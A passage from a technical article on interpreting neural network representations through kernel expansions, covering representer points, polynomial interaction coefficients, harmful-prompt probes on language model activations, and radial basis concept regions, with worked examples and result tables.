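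They tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The refit took less than a minute, and the surrogate's probabilities had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's on both training and test images. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mainly shows agreement on clear cases.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether the weights help to find labelling errors. They flipped 40% of the labels in a task of telling automobiles from horses, which left a logistic regression with a test accuracy of 55%. A simulated user then checked training images in order of |α_ij|, corrected the wrong labels and retrained the model. This order uncovered about as many errors as influence functions and led to higher test accuracy. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test input would change if a training sample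 were removed. Both methods beat a random order.

This success is unsurprising given the formula, because a mislabelled image usually has a large error. The test also leaves out the similarity h_i·h. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, object that such experiments measure a training sample's influence on itself, whereas most users want to know its influence on other inputs.

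There is less evidence about explanations of single predictions. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. In its training set, it misclassified 8 antelopes, 6 of them as deer. The same four mislabelled training images were among the strongest negative examples for all 12 test images mistaken for deer. Yeh and colleagues suggest removing such images or allowing several labels per image, but they do not report retraining the network to see whether the errors disappeared.

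The method is fast enough for interactive use. After a single refit of about 7 seconds on CIFAR-10, explaining a test image took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. Much of this speed comes from ignoring every layer but the last. The formula treats h_i as fixed, although sample i also helped train the layers that produce it. Madsen and colleagues consider this a drawback and describe the evidence on text as anecdotal.

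### Why the example weights are not unique

Let H be the n by d matrix whose rows are the latent representations. The linear kernel matrix is K = HHᵀ, so its rank is at most d. With more samples than dimensions, there must be nonzero vectors v for which Kv = 0. For any such v,

0 = vᵀKv = ‖Σ_i v_i h_i‖²,

so the samples weighted by v add up to zero. Adding v to the example weights therefore leaves w unchanged, and with it the score of every possible input. For 50,000 images and 512 units, there are at least 49,488 independent ways to change the weights without changing the function.

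The four samples from the previous section, A = (1, 1), B = (−1, −1), C = (1, −1) and D = (−1, 1), have two units, so there are at least two such vectors. One is (1, 1, 0, 0), because A and B cancel. Suppose the label is now the sign of the first coordinate, which makes A and C positive and B and D negative. The function f(h) = a, with w = (1, 0), fits these labels exactly. Each row below adds a different multiple of (1, 1, 0, 0) to the same weights and breaks down the score of a new input at (2, 1).

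| Weights on A, B, C, D | w | Contributions of A, B, C, D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.25, −0.25 | (1, 0) | 1.5, 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 |
| 10.25, 9.75, 0.25, −0.25 | (1, 0) | 30.75, −29.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 |

Depending on the row, B supports the score as much as A does, has no effect, or is by far the strongest evidence against it. The function's outputs are identical in every row, so no experiment on them could show which row is right.

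A penalty on ‖f‖ doesn't settle the matter by itself. It selects one function, and every row describes the same function. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, work out what remains undetermined. They write the penalty as (λ/2)‖f‖² and average the losses L_i over the samples. Setting the derivative with respect to the weights to zero gives

K(λα + u/n) = 0, where u_i = ∂L_i/∂f(h_i).

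The expression in brackets can be any vector that K sends to zero. Their Proposition 8 accordingly gives the solutions as α* + v, where Kv = 0 and

α*_i = −u_i/(nλ).

Proposition 9 confirms that v contributes nothing to the function at any input. Tsai and colleagues choose α* because it measures how sensitive the loss is to the prediction on each sample. With the linear kernel on the last layer, α* gives the weights of representer point selection. The earlier formula has a factor of 2 because its penalty is written without the ½.

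This choice is reasonable because it gives one definite answer and assigns equal weights to two identical images with the same label. For the relabelled samples, kernel ridge regression follows the same rule and gives α = y/(4 + λ), which approaches the first row of the table as λ shrinks.

But α* also contains errors that the function cannot fix. No linear function can fit the original labels, and the weights for them in the previous section were 10 and −10 at λ = 0.1, even though the function was zero everywhere. The smallest weights that describe that function are all zero. A person reading the list would see four examples with large weights, although the function does not distinguish between any inputs.

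Tsai and colleagues also tested how much the choice of weights matters. For each test input, they removed the training samples that a method ranked as most negative, up to 10% of the training set, then retrained the network and measured how much its score rose. The networks were small, with three layers and two classes. The table compares representer points with weights that accumulate each sample's loss derivative during training. Both use the last-layer linear kernel.

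| Dataset | Representer points | Weights accumulated during training | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.51 | 3.44 | −0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1.65 | 2.26 | 0.14 |
| Toxicity (online comments) | 0.37 | 1.34 | 0.15 |
| AGnews (news articles) | 0.86 | 2.14 | 0.19 |

The accumulated weights did better on all four datasets, and on the toxicity data representer points were not much better than random selection. This is probably because loss derivatives become small and uninformative by the end of training. However, the accumulated weights need not reproduce the surrogate's function, so they better predict what happens after retraining but don't necessarily explain the final scores better.

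### Sparse weights from a support vector machine

Representer point selection gives every training sample some weight because the errors y_ij − p_ij are never exactly zero. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024; a later version is called DualXDA) gives weight to fewer samples by replacing the last layer with a multiclass support vector machine. The fit penalises training samples whose true class does not outscore every other class by a margin.

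The solution contains a number s_ij ≥ 0 for each sample i and each rival class j, which is positive only if class j comes within the margin. In the score for class c, a sample of that class has the weight Σ_{j≠c} s_ij, and any other sample has the weight −s_ic. For example, a photograph of a cat that the classifier nearly mistakes for a dog counts in favour of "cat" and against "dog". A photograph of a cat far from every boundary has zero weight in every score.

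The penalty on violations controls how many samples remain, and Yolcu and colleagues warn that too few may miss some of the model's behaviour. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, they report results comparable to other methods with much less computation. They justify the surrogate with theoretical work in which gradient descent drives certain networks towards a maximum-margin solution. The fit uses the training labels and contains no term for agreement with the network.

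The numbers of samples and dimensions affect how sparse the result can be. When Schmalwasser and colleagues separated 50 concept images from 50 random ones in a 100,352-dimensional layer of ResNet50, 77% of the concept images and 98% of the random ones became support vectors. With a last layer of a few hundred units and tens of thousands of training images, a much larger share of the images can have zero weight.

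A short list of examples can still be arbitrary. For the four samples labelled by their first coordinate, the support vector classifier has w = (1, 0), and all four lie exactly on the margin. Weights of 0.5 on A and −0.5 on D produce this w, and so do weights of 0.5 on C and −0.5 on B. Both solutions are optimal, and they share no examples. Exact ties should be rare in real activations, but with a near-tie, a small change in the data could replace one set of examples with another.

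### Dot products, cosines and distances

Even with fixed weights, the ranking of examples for a given input depends on the similarity h_i·h. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared the dot product with Euclidean distance and with cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The paper used no example weights and took the most similar training sample as the explanation.

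Hanawa and colleagues applied three tests. A similarity score fails the model randomisation test if it ranks the training samples in nearly the same order for a trained network and an untrained one, because the ranking then has little to do with what the network learned. The identical class test checks whether the most similar training sample belongs to the class the network predicted. For the identical subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two, trained a network on the merged classes, and checked whether the most similar training sample came from the same original class as the input. The table gives success rates for the last hidden layer, averaged over two image, two text and two tabular datasets.

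| Similarity | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Euclidean distance | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |

The dot product had a lower average success rate on the last hidden layer (0.621) than cosine similarity had on the raw inputs (0.669). The loss from using the dot product therefore outweighed the gain from using the learned representation. Results varied widely across datasets and models, with a standard deviation of 0.344 for the dot product on the identical class test.

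Hanawa and colleagues attribute the failures to vector length. The dot product of a training vector h_i and an input vector h equals ‖h_i‖‖h‖ times the cosine of the angle between them, so a long vector can outrank a better match. For an input at (1, 0), a training sample at the same point has a dot product of 1, while a sample at (2, 10) has a dot product of 2, although its cosine with the input is only about 0.2. More generally, a sample outranks an exact copy of the input whenever its length times its cosine with the input exceeds the input's length. A few very long vectors can therefore appear at the top of the list for many unrelated inputs.

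Hanawa and colleagues observed this in three measures that take dot products of loss gradients, including influence functions. On CIFAR-10, these measures repeatedly selected the same few training images, whatever the class of the test image, and those images had exceptionally large norms. Cosine similarity between gradients avoided the problem and reached 0.996 on the identical class test.

Replacing the dot product with the cosine in a finished expansion would make the list more plausible but less faithful. The terms would no longer add up to f(h), and a sample with a long vector does contribute more to a linear score. The identical class and subclass tests measure plausibility, so a faithful list could fail them if the function depends heavily on a few extreme samples.

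A researcher can instead scale every h to length one before fitting the weights, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine. The surrogate then ignores the length of h. If the network's last layer has no constant terms, this scaling never changes which class scores highest, but it does change the probabilities, so the surrogate may not match the network's confidence.

It is also possible to leave the function alone and write each term as

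α_i h_i·h = (α_i‖h_i‖) · ‖h‖ · cos(h_i, h).

The terms still add up to the exact score. Listing α_i‖h_i‖ beside the cosine lets the reader see whether an example ranks high because it resembles the input or because it has a large weight or a long vector.

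## The polynomial kernel and interactions between latent coordinates

With a linear kernel, raising one latent coordinate by 1 always changes the score by the same amount. The polynomial kernel adds products of coordinates, so the effect of changing one coordinate can depend on the values of others. These products let it recover the rule ab in the four-sample example, which no linear function could fit. *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, 2022) presents polynomial models as inherently interpretable, and a product does at least show which quantities act together. In a latent representation, though, those quantities are hidden units, and there may be thousands of them.

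### What the kernel contains

For degree 2, multiplying out the kernel gives

(c + h·h')² = c² + 2c Σ_a h_a h'_a + Σ_a h_a² h'_a² + 2 Σ_{a<b} h_a h_b h'_a h'_b.

Each term in the kernel's expansion is the product of an expression in h and the same expression in h'. The features are therefore the constant c, the scaled coordinates √(2c)·h_a, the squares h_a², and the scaled products √2·h_a h_b of two different coordinates.

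The multipliers determine how heavily the fit penalises each kind of term. If f has the coefficients β_0 on the constant, β_a on h_a, β_aa on h_a² and β_ab on h_a h_b, then

‖f‖² = β_0²/c² + Σ β_a²/(2c) + Σ β_aa² + Σ β_ab²/2.

A coefficient on a product is penalized half as much as the same coefficient on a square, and the penalty on linear terms falls as the offset c grows. *Understanding Support Vector Machines with Polynomial Kernels* (Vinge and McKelvey, 2019) derives a similar weighting for the margin of a support vector machine and describes the offset as balancing the linear and quadratic parts.

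For a kernel of degree p, the degree-m term is C(p, m)·c^(p−m)·(h·h')^m, where C(p, m) is the binomial coefficient. At p = 5, raising c from 1 to 2 increases the coefficient of the linear term from 5 to 80 and leaves the coefficient of the fifth-degree term at 1.

A suitable c also depends on the length of h. With 4,096 standardised units, the squared length of h averages 4,096. When the degree-2 kernel compares a vector of that length with itself at c = 1, the linear part contributes about 8,000 and the quadratic part about 16.8 million. The two parts are equal at c = 2,048. A researcher who leaves c at 1 is fitting an almost purely quadratic function, perhaps without realising it. Some software multiplies the dot product by a small constant first, which has the same effect as a larger c.

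### Counting and recovering the coefficients

A polynomial of degree p in d coordinates has C(d + p, p) terms. For d = 4,096, there are 8,394,753 terms up to degree 2: one constant, 4,096 single coordinates, 4,096 squares and 8,386,560 products of two different coordinates. Up to degree 3, there are about 11.5 billion.

The kernel trick avoids storing these terms, and as *Sparse Hierarchical Regression with Polynomials* (2017) explains, their number does not affect the size of the fitting problem. The coefficients are still there implicitly, and a reader who wants to know which units interact has to recover them from the example weights. For degree 2, the expansion is

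f(h) = c² Σ_i α_i + 2c (Σ_i α_i h_i)·h + hᵀBh, with B = Σ_i α_i h_i h_iᵀ.

The coefficient on h_a² is B_aa, and the coefficient on h_a h_b is 2B_ab. Each entry of B is a weighted sum of the product of two activations over the stored samples. Since the weights in a support vector classifier have the same signs as the labels, Vinge and McKelvey interpret B as the difference between two weighted correlation matrices. A pair of units gets a large positive coefficient if they are strongly active together in samples with the concept but not in samples without it.

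*Expanding Polynomial Kernels for Global and Local Explanations of Support Vector Machines* (Vinge, Byttner and Lundström, 2025) extends the recovery to interactions of any order. The result is exact because it rewrites the same function. In the documentation for the accompanying Python package, *ExplainPolySVM* on PyPI, Vinge gives an example with 30 measurements from a breast cancer dataset. A degree-2 classifier reached 97.3% accuracy, and 29 of the 30 individual measurements ranked above all the quadratic terms in importance. Vinge concludes that a linear model could be enough. The expansion is useful here partly because each measurement has a name and there are only 496 terms.

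Vinge also advises against using many coordinates or a high degree, because both take more memory and make the model harder to explain. For latent representations at degree 2, reading the coefficients is a more serious problem than storing them. The matrix B for 4,096 units takes up about 67 megabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory, but reading its coefficients at one per second would take 97 days.

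The samples also constrain individual coefficients only weakly. With 400 training samples, 400 example weights determine all 8.4 million coefficients, and many other polynomials would fit the same labels. The penalty determines which of them is selected, and it tends to spread a coefficient over similar units. If two units always have the same activation a, and the label depends on a times a third unit b, the fit gives each of the two products half the coefficient. With 50 such copies, each product would get a fiftieth, and they might all fall well below the top of a ranked list.

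### Interactions depend on the choice of axes

Rotating latent space replaces every h with Qh, where Q is a rotation matrix. Dot products don't change, because (Qh)·(Qh') = h·h', so the kernel matrix, the example weights and all the scores stay the same unless someone rescales individual coordinates afterwards. But B becomes QBQᵀ, so the coefficients on products of coordinates change.

Take the function ab and turn the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2, and

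ab = (u² − v²)/2.

The function consists of a single interaction term in the original coordinates, but of two squared terms and no interaction in the new ones. Neither the kernel matrix nor the predictions give a reason to prefer one description over the other. Whether two units interact therefore depends on the axes as well as the function, and saying that they do is informative only if there is a reason to prefer those axes.

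Some descriptions, such as "this classifier is mostly quadratic", remain true when the coordinates are rotated, because a rotation preserves the degree of each term and the sum of the squared entries of B. They can still depend on centring, since adding a constant t to both coordinates turns ab into ab + t(a + b) + t², which introduces a linear part.

Whether a layer has preferred axes depends on the network. An activation function that acts on each unit separately creates preferred axes, because rotating the vector before applying the function would generally change the network's output. A transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, has no such function acting on it directly, so adjusting the surrounding weight matrices can largely compensate for a rotation. Even when a layer has preferred axes, a unit may respond to several unrelated things, and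 then the product of two units' activations has no simple meaning either.

### Truncated polynomial classifiers

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, fitted polynomials to the activations of language models in order to detect harmful prompts. They average the residual-stream vectors of all tokens at one layer to get h, and compute

P_m(h) = w_0 + w·h + Σ_{k=2}^{m} Σ_{r=1}^{R} λ_kr (u_kr·h)^k.

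The first two terms form a linear probe. Each further degree k adds R learned directions u_kr, each with its own coefficient λ_kr. A logistic function then turns the score into the probability that the prompt is harmful.

Oldfield and colleagues train these weights directly, without a kernel matrix. The formula still resembles a kernel expansion, because (u·h)^k is the value of a polynomial kernel with c = 0. However, the vectors u_kr are learned and do not correspond to stored prompts, so there are no example weights to read, and the coefficients on coordinates are the only built-in explanation.

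The learned directions keep the number of parameters manageable. Gemma 3 27B, one of the models tested, has 5,376 coordinates per layer, so a full table of fifth-degree weights would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ entries. Expanding (u·h)² gives the sum of u_a u_b h_a h_b over all pairs, so a few directions can assign a weight to every pair. With R = 64 and degrees up to 5, the classifier has 1,381,889 parameters. *Augmenting Deep Classifiers with Polynomial Neural Networks* (Chrysos, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2021) had used a related low-rank form with separate weights for each factor in a product. Oldfield and colleagues follow Dubey and colleagues in using the same direction for every factor, so h_a h_b and h_b h_a share one weight.

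Oldfield and colleagues train one degree at a time. They first fit the linear probe by logistic regression and freeze it. They then train the degree-2 term to improve the combined prediction, freeze that, and continue up to degree 5. A user can stop the calculation at any degree and still have a working classifier. When the researchers trained all the degrees together, the classifiers that stopped at a lower degree were unreliable. Training in stages also affects the explanation, because the quadratic term only corrects what the linear probe got wrong. A kernel fits all degrees at once and may divide the same function among them differently.

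The user can fix the degree in advance or let it depend on the prompt. In the second case, the calculation stops as soon as the predicted probability is far enough from 0.5. On Gemma, stopping early often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues trained the classifiers on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many written to evade detection. It has 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples. The table gives test F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. Each score averages five training runs, using whichever of two layers did better on validation data. The neural probe is a small network with one hidden layer and about as many parameters as the polynomial.

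| Model | Linear probe | Pairwise products only | Neural probe | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe did slightly better than the linear and neural probes on all four models, leading the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. On Qwen3, its lead over the linear probe was 1.85 points on validation data but almost disappeared on the test set. Averaging over training runs doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 1,700 test prompts. For an accuracy near 88%, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, although comparing probes on the same prompts reduces the uncertainty in the difference between them. On Llama, the probe with only pairwise products did best, so there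 is no sign that higher degrees helped there.

The differences were larger in some narrower tests on Gemma. The polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about private information and on prompts about social stereotypes. On ToxicChat, a separate dataset of user prompts, it reached an F1 score of 57.7, compared with 46.3 for the linear probe and 53.0 for a neural probe with several layers. It also reduced the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged from 12.5% to 8.0%.

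To explain a single prediction, Oldfield and colleagues calculate each pair of coordinates' contribution, which is the pair's coefficient times h_a h_b. For a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the polynomial up to degree 2 gave a score of 18.11. Two of the largest contributions came from coordinate 4830 paired with coordinates 2483 and 4916. Each was 0.005, about 0.03% of the score, and there are over 14 million pairs. The contributions are exact, so the explanation is faithful to the probe, but they acknowledge that the combinations are dense and not obviously legible to people.

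These pairs are even harder to interpret because the coordinates belong to the residual stream, where the choice of axes is largely arbitrary. Also, h is an average over tokens, so a product can be large even if the two coordinates were never active on the same token.

Oldfield and colleagues suggest applying polynomials to more interpretable coordinates, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites h as a combination of a few learned directions, many of which people can label. *PolySAE* (2026) similarly adds products of two and three features to the part of the autoencoder that reconstructs h. Across four language models with up to 2 billion parameters, this improved the F1 scores of probes by 8% on average, with comparable reconstruction. The strength of an interaction had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the features occurred together, so the products do not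 just reflect which features tend to appear in the same text. Better probing does not show that people can read the interactions, but they can at least check a product of two labelled features.

### Splitting a function by interaction order and degree

When there are too many coefficients to read, a summary may still be useful, such as the shares of a function that come from single variables and from pairs. These shares are hard to interpret with ordinary powers because the powers overlap. For example, the square of a variable is never negative, so it partly duplicates the constant. *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels* (Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas, 2026) avoids the overlap by building the kernel from orthogonal polynomials.

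For one variable x, they take polynomials φ_0, φ_1, …, φ_m of increasing degree. Under a chosen reference distribution, the average of φ_j φ_k is 0 if j and k differ and 1 if they are equal. For a uniform distribution on [−1, 1], the first three are 1, √3·x and √5(3x² − 1)/2. The kernel for one variable is Σ_k φ_k(x)φ_k(x'), and the full kernel is the product of these over all d variables. Multiplying it out gives (m + 1)^d basis functions, each of which is a product of one polynomial per variable. The coefficient of a basis function φ is

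b_φ = Σ_i α_i φ(x_i),

and ‖f‖² is the sum of all the squared coefficients.

Each basis function has an interaction order, the number of variables it depends on, and a total degree. For example, φ_2(x_1)φ_1(x_3) has order 2 and degree 3. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues add up the squared coefficients for each combination of order and degree and divide each total by ‖f‖², which gives shares that sum to 1. Computing these shares leaves the classifier unchanged. The method requires a classifier trained with a kernel built from these basis functions, so it does not apply directly to one trained with (c + h·h')^p.

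They first tried it on four problems with two variables and m = 2, which gives nine basis functions.

| Rule behind the labels | Share from single variables | Share from the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in x_1 plus linear in x_2 | 0.8144 | 0.1856 |
| Quadratic in x_1 plus linear in x_2 | 0.9955 | 0.0045 |
| Linear in both, plus their product | 0.7367 | 0.2633 |
| Product of x_1 and x_2 only | 0.0020 | 0.9980 |

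All four classifiers have 90% test accuracy, but only because Soto-Larrosa and colleagues selected and labelled the test points to make the scores equal. The shares mostly match the rules, except that 19% of the squared norm for the purely linear rule comes from an interaction the rule does not contain. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues point out that the method describes the fitted function, which can differ from the process that produced the labels. The shares also depend on the axes. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the product of x_1 and x_2 is a difference of squares, so its pair share would be 0 instead of 1.

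The pair share also depends on the choice of polynomials. On 300 points arranged in two interleaved spirals, five versions of the kernel reached accuracies of 97% to 99%, but their pair shares ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. A reader who saw only one of these shares might mistake it for a property of the data.

The only real dataset in the paper describes 310 patients by six measurements of the pelvis and lower spine. With m = 2, the classifier has 729 basis functions and a test accuracy of 83.5%. Interactions of three or more variables account for 80% of the squared norm, partly because they make up 656 of the 729 basis functions, or 90%. The average single-variable term has about four times the share of the average interaction of this kind, so the 80% total does not by itself show that the diagnosis depends on complicated combinations. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues have not yet tested whether the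 shares stay stable when the training sample changes.

They did not try the method on learned representations, and it would not carry over directly to a wide layer. With 4,096 coordinates and m = 2, the number of basis functions has 1,955 digits. The kernel would also break down. If the coordinates are independent and follow the reference distribution, a sample's similarity to itself averages (m + 1)^d, while its similarity to another sample averages 1. Each sample would then resemble almost nothing but itself, as happens with a radial basis kernel when γ is much too large. A researcher would first have to reduce h to a few coordinates, and the shares would depend on which ones they kept.

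## The radial basis kernel and regions of latent space

With a linear or polynomial kernel, a stored sample can affect the score of inputs far from it, and the effect often grows as the input moves away from the origin. With the radial basis kernel, a sample's effect is greatest at its own position and fades in every direction, so a person can read a high score as "this input lies near these examples". The accuracy of that reading depends on γ and on how the samples are spread in latent space.

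### Locality

Sample i contributes α_i exp(−γ‖h − h_i‖²) to the score. This equals α_i when h coincides with h_i, and falls to 37% of α_i at a distance of 1/√γ, 2% at twice that distance, and about 0.01% at three times. In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) write the kernel as exp(−‖h − h'‖²/2σ²) and describe each stored activation as having influence within a radius of about σ. The cut-off is gradual, since the kernel is still 0.61 at a distance of σ and drops to 0.01 only at 3σ.

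If no stored sample lies within a distance r of the input, the absolute value of the weighted sum is at most e^(−γr²) Σ|α_i|. A support vector classifier adds a constant to that sum, and the constant alone decides the label when the input is far from all the samples. If the constant is positive, the classifier labels a photograph unlike anything in the training set "striped". A user can catch this by checking whether the kernel values are all near zero.

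Locality also limits how many samples one can discard. Crabbé and van der Schaar first tried using only the support vectors to find which pixels matter for a concept. The importance scores often vanished, probably because the input was not close to any support vector, so they went back to using all the samples.

### How γ changes the explanation

In the four-sample example, A = (1, 1) and B = (−1, −1) have the label +1, and C = (1, −1) and D = (−1, 1) have the label −1. The table breaks down the score of a new input at (0.5, 0.5) when the expansion fits all four labels exactly.

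| γ | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 647.2 | 621.8 | −634.4 | −634.4 | about 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 2.21 | 0.81 | −1.34 | −1.34 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 0.000004 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.000004 |

At γ = 25, the explanation is short and clear, because only A contributes. But the score is practically zero, so the reader learns only that A is the nearest sample. At γ = 0.01, the nearest sample contributes only 4% more than the farthest.

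Even at the moderate value, γ = 0.25, the explanation "this input lies near A" is true but does not account for the score. A makes the largest contribution, but C and D together outweigh it, so the score is positive only because of B, the most distant sample.

The behaviour at very small γ follows from the approximation exp(−γs) ≈ 1 − γs. If the example weights sum to zero, substituting it into the expansion gives

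f(h) ≈ 2γ (Σ_i α_i h_i)·h + constant,

which is a linear function. This applies directly to the concept density, in which samples with and without the concept have equal and opposite weights. As γ shrinks, the density comes to depend only on the direction between the two means.

Fitted weights can behave differently because they may grow as γ shrinks. In the four-sample example with λ = 0, they grow roughly as 1/(16γ²), which magnifies the terms that the approximation leaves out. The function then approaches ab, the same rule obtained with the polynomial kernel.

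At very large γ, the kernel matrix approaches the identity, and kernel ridge regression gives each sample a weight of about y_i/(1 + λ). If the nearest sample is at distance r_1 and the next at r_2, the nearest is exp(γ(r_2² − r_1²)) times as similar to the input. This ratio grows without limit as γ increases, so the sign of the score eventually matches the label of the nearest sample.

### Why distances lose contrast in high dimensions

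If a layer has d units with independent Gaussian activations of variance v, the squared distance between two samples has a mean of 2vd and a standard deviation of v√(8d). The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is therefore √(2/d), which is 100% for two units, 5% for 768 and 2% for 4,096.

With 4,096 units and γ set to one over the median squared distance, the typical kernel value is 0.37, and about two thirds of all pairs fall between 0.360 and 0.376. Among 400 stored samples, the one nearest to a new input would typically be only about 6% more similar to that input than the average sample, so describing it as "near" would tell a reader little.

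Raising γ restores the contrast but shrinks the similarities. At 20 times that γ, the nearest sample would be about three times as similar as the average one, but the average similarity would be about two billionths. The kernel matrix would then be almost the identity, which would cause the problems described above.

Real activations are correlated and often form clusters, so the loss of contrast is usually less severe. If s_1, s_2, … are the variances along the principal directions of a Gaussian cloud, the relevant number of dimensions is (Σ s_a)²/Σ s_a² instead of d. A layer with 4,096 units that varies equally in only 20 directions has a relative spread of 32%. Researchers can check for loss of contrast by looking at the off-diagonal entries of K. If these are nearly all equal, a list of nearest examples gives little information.

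A classifier can still be accurate in that situation, because large weights can magnify small differences in similarity. But when the squared distances vary little, the exponential is almost linear over their range. The expansion then behaves much like a linear one, so its accuracy is not evidence that the concept occupies separate regions.

### The radial basis kernel as a sum of polynomials

The same tendency shows up in a power series. For latent representations of length one, ‖h − h'‖² = 2 − 2h·h', and therefore

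exp(−γ‖h − h'‖²) = e^(−2γ) exp(2γ h·h') = Σ_n w_n (h·h')^n, with w_n = e^(−2γ)(2γ)^n/n!.

The radial basis kernel is thus a weighted sum of polynomial kernels of every degree. The weight w_n on the kernel of degree n is the probability of n under a Poisson distribution with mean 2γ, so the weights add up to 1 and the average degree is 2γ.

| Degree | Weight, γ = 0.5 | Term when h·h' = 0.5, γ = 0.5 | Weight, γ = 5 |
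|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.046 | 0.0023 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.0077 | 0.0076 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.0010 | 0.019 |
| 5 and above | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.971 |

At γ = 0.5, the constant, linear and quadratic terms have 92% of the weight. At γ = 5, terms of degree 5 and above have 97%, which is why a large γ lets the function change sharply from one sample to the next.

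These weights apply to identical vectors, and the higher-degree terms shrink faster as the vectors move apart. Two unrelated unit vectors with 4,096 coordinates typically have a dot product of about 1/64, so at γ = 0.5 the quadratic term is 128 times smaller than the linear one. The median heuristic would give roughly this γ for such vectors, because unit vectors at right angles have a squared distance of 2.

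Ma, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Performance Discrepancy in Cross-Domain 3D Class-Incremental Learning*, tested how many terms of the series are useful. They took normalised features from a frozen network for three-dimensional shapes, cut the series off at a chosen degree, and fitted a ridge regression to recognise objects. Accuracy rose as the highest degree went from 1 to 4, both on computer-designed shapes and on scans or reconstructions of real objects. Beyond 4, it levelled off for the designed shapes and fell slightly for the real ones. This decline may come from compression rather than from the higher degrees themselves, because they compressed all the terms into 10,000 features and each added degree left less room for the others.

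Without normalisation, the series contains (2γ)^n/n! times (h·h')^n, and the kernel has two more factors, e^(−γ‖h‖²) and e^(−γ‖h'‖²). These two factors stop a long vector from scoring high just because of its length, as it can with a dot product.

### Which changes to latent space leave the kernel alone

The kernels also differ in how they respond when the same transformation applies to every latent representation.

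| Transformation | Linear and polynomial kernels | Radial basis kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | unchanged | unchanged |
| Shift by one fixed vector | changed | unchanged |
| Stretching one coordinate | changed | changed |

Adding a vector t to both h and h' changes their dot product from h·h' to h·h' + t·h + t·h' + ‖t‖², but does not change the distance between them. The radial basis kernel depends only on this distance, so it is unchanged by every distance-preserving map of latent space, each of which is a rotation or reflection followed by a shift.

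Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that their explanations also have this property. The concept density is computed only from kernel values, so it cannot change. The support vector classifier solves the same optimisation problem as before, so its example weights, its constant and the label it gives each input stay the same. They argue that explanations should behave this way because transforming a layer and undoing the transformation in the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged.

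The radial basis kernel's advantage over a linear kernel is smaller than it appears in the table, because shifting the representations doesn't change the labels from a linear support vector classifier with a constant either. The example weights in such a classifier sum to zero, so the extra terms from the shift cancel during fitting, and the constant absorbs what remains when the classifier scores a new input. A shift can change a polynomial classifier's labels because it mixes terms of different degrees, but centring the representations first prevents this.

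The argument also doesn't cover every change that preserves the network's output. Multiplying a unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output the same, but it changes the distances and can change the concept's region. Explanations based on any of the three kernels therefore depend partly on a choice of scale that doesn't affect the network's output.

### Concept activation regions

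Concept activation vectors rely on the assumption that a hyperplane separates the samples with a concept from those without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the radial basis kernel to avoid this assumption. They give the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Its last layer is linear, so training pushes the penultimate layer to make the classes linearly separable, but training does not require a hyperplane to separate the striped animals from the others.

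The four samples above have this arrangement if A is a tiger, B a zebra, C a lion and D a cow. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so a linear layer can recognise every class. But no straight line separates the tiger and zebra from the lion and cow.

This example depends on having few dimensions. In three or more dimensions, the centres of the four classes need not lie in a common plane, and if they don't, a hyperplane can separate the centres of any group of classes from the rest. Ten classes need at least nine dimensions for the same guarantee. In the experiments, the digit network has only five units in its penultimate layer, so the problem can easily arise there. It is less likely in the bird network, which has 2,048 units for 200 species, although variation within each species can still prevent a clean separation.

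Crabbé and van der Schaar assume "concept smoothness" instead of a separating hyperplane. Under this assumption, latent space divides into one region where the concept is mostly present and another where it is mostly absent, and two nearby points in a densely populated area belong to the same region. A concept may then occupy several separate clusters. Linear separation is the special case in which the border between the regions is a hyperplane.

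They measure how densely the samples surround a point with the concept density,

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ_i k(h, h_i⁺) − (1/N) Σ_i k(h, h_i⁻),

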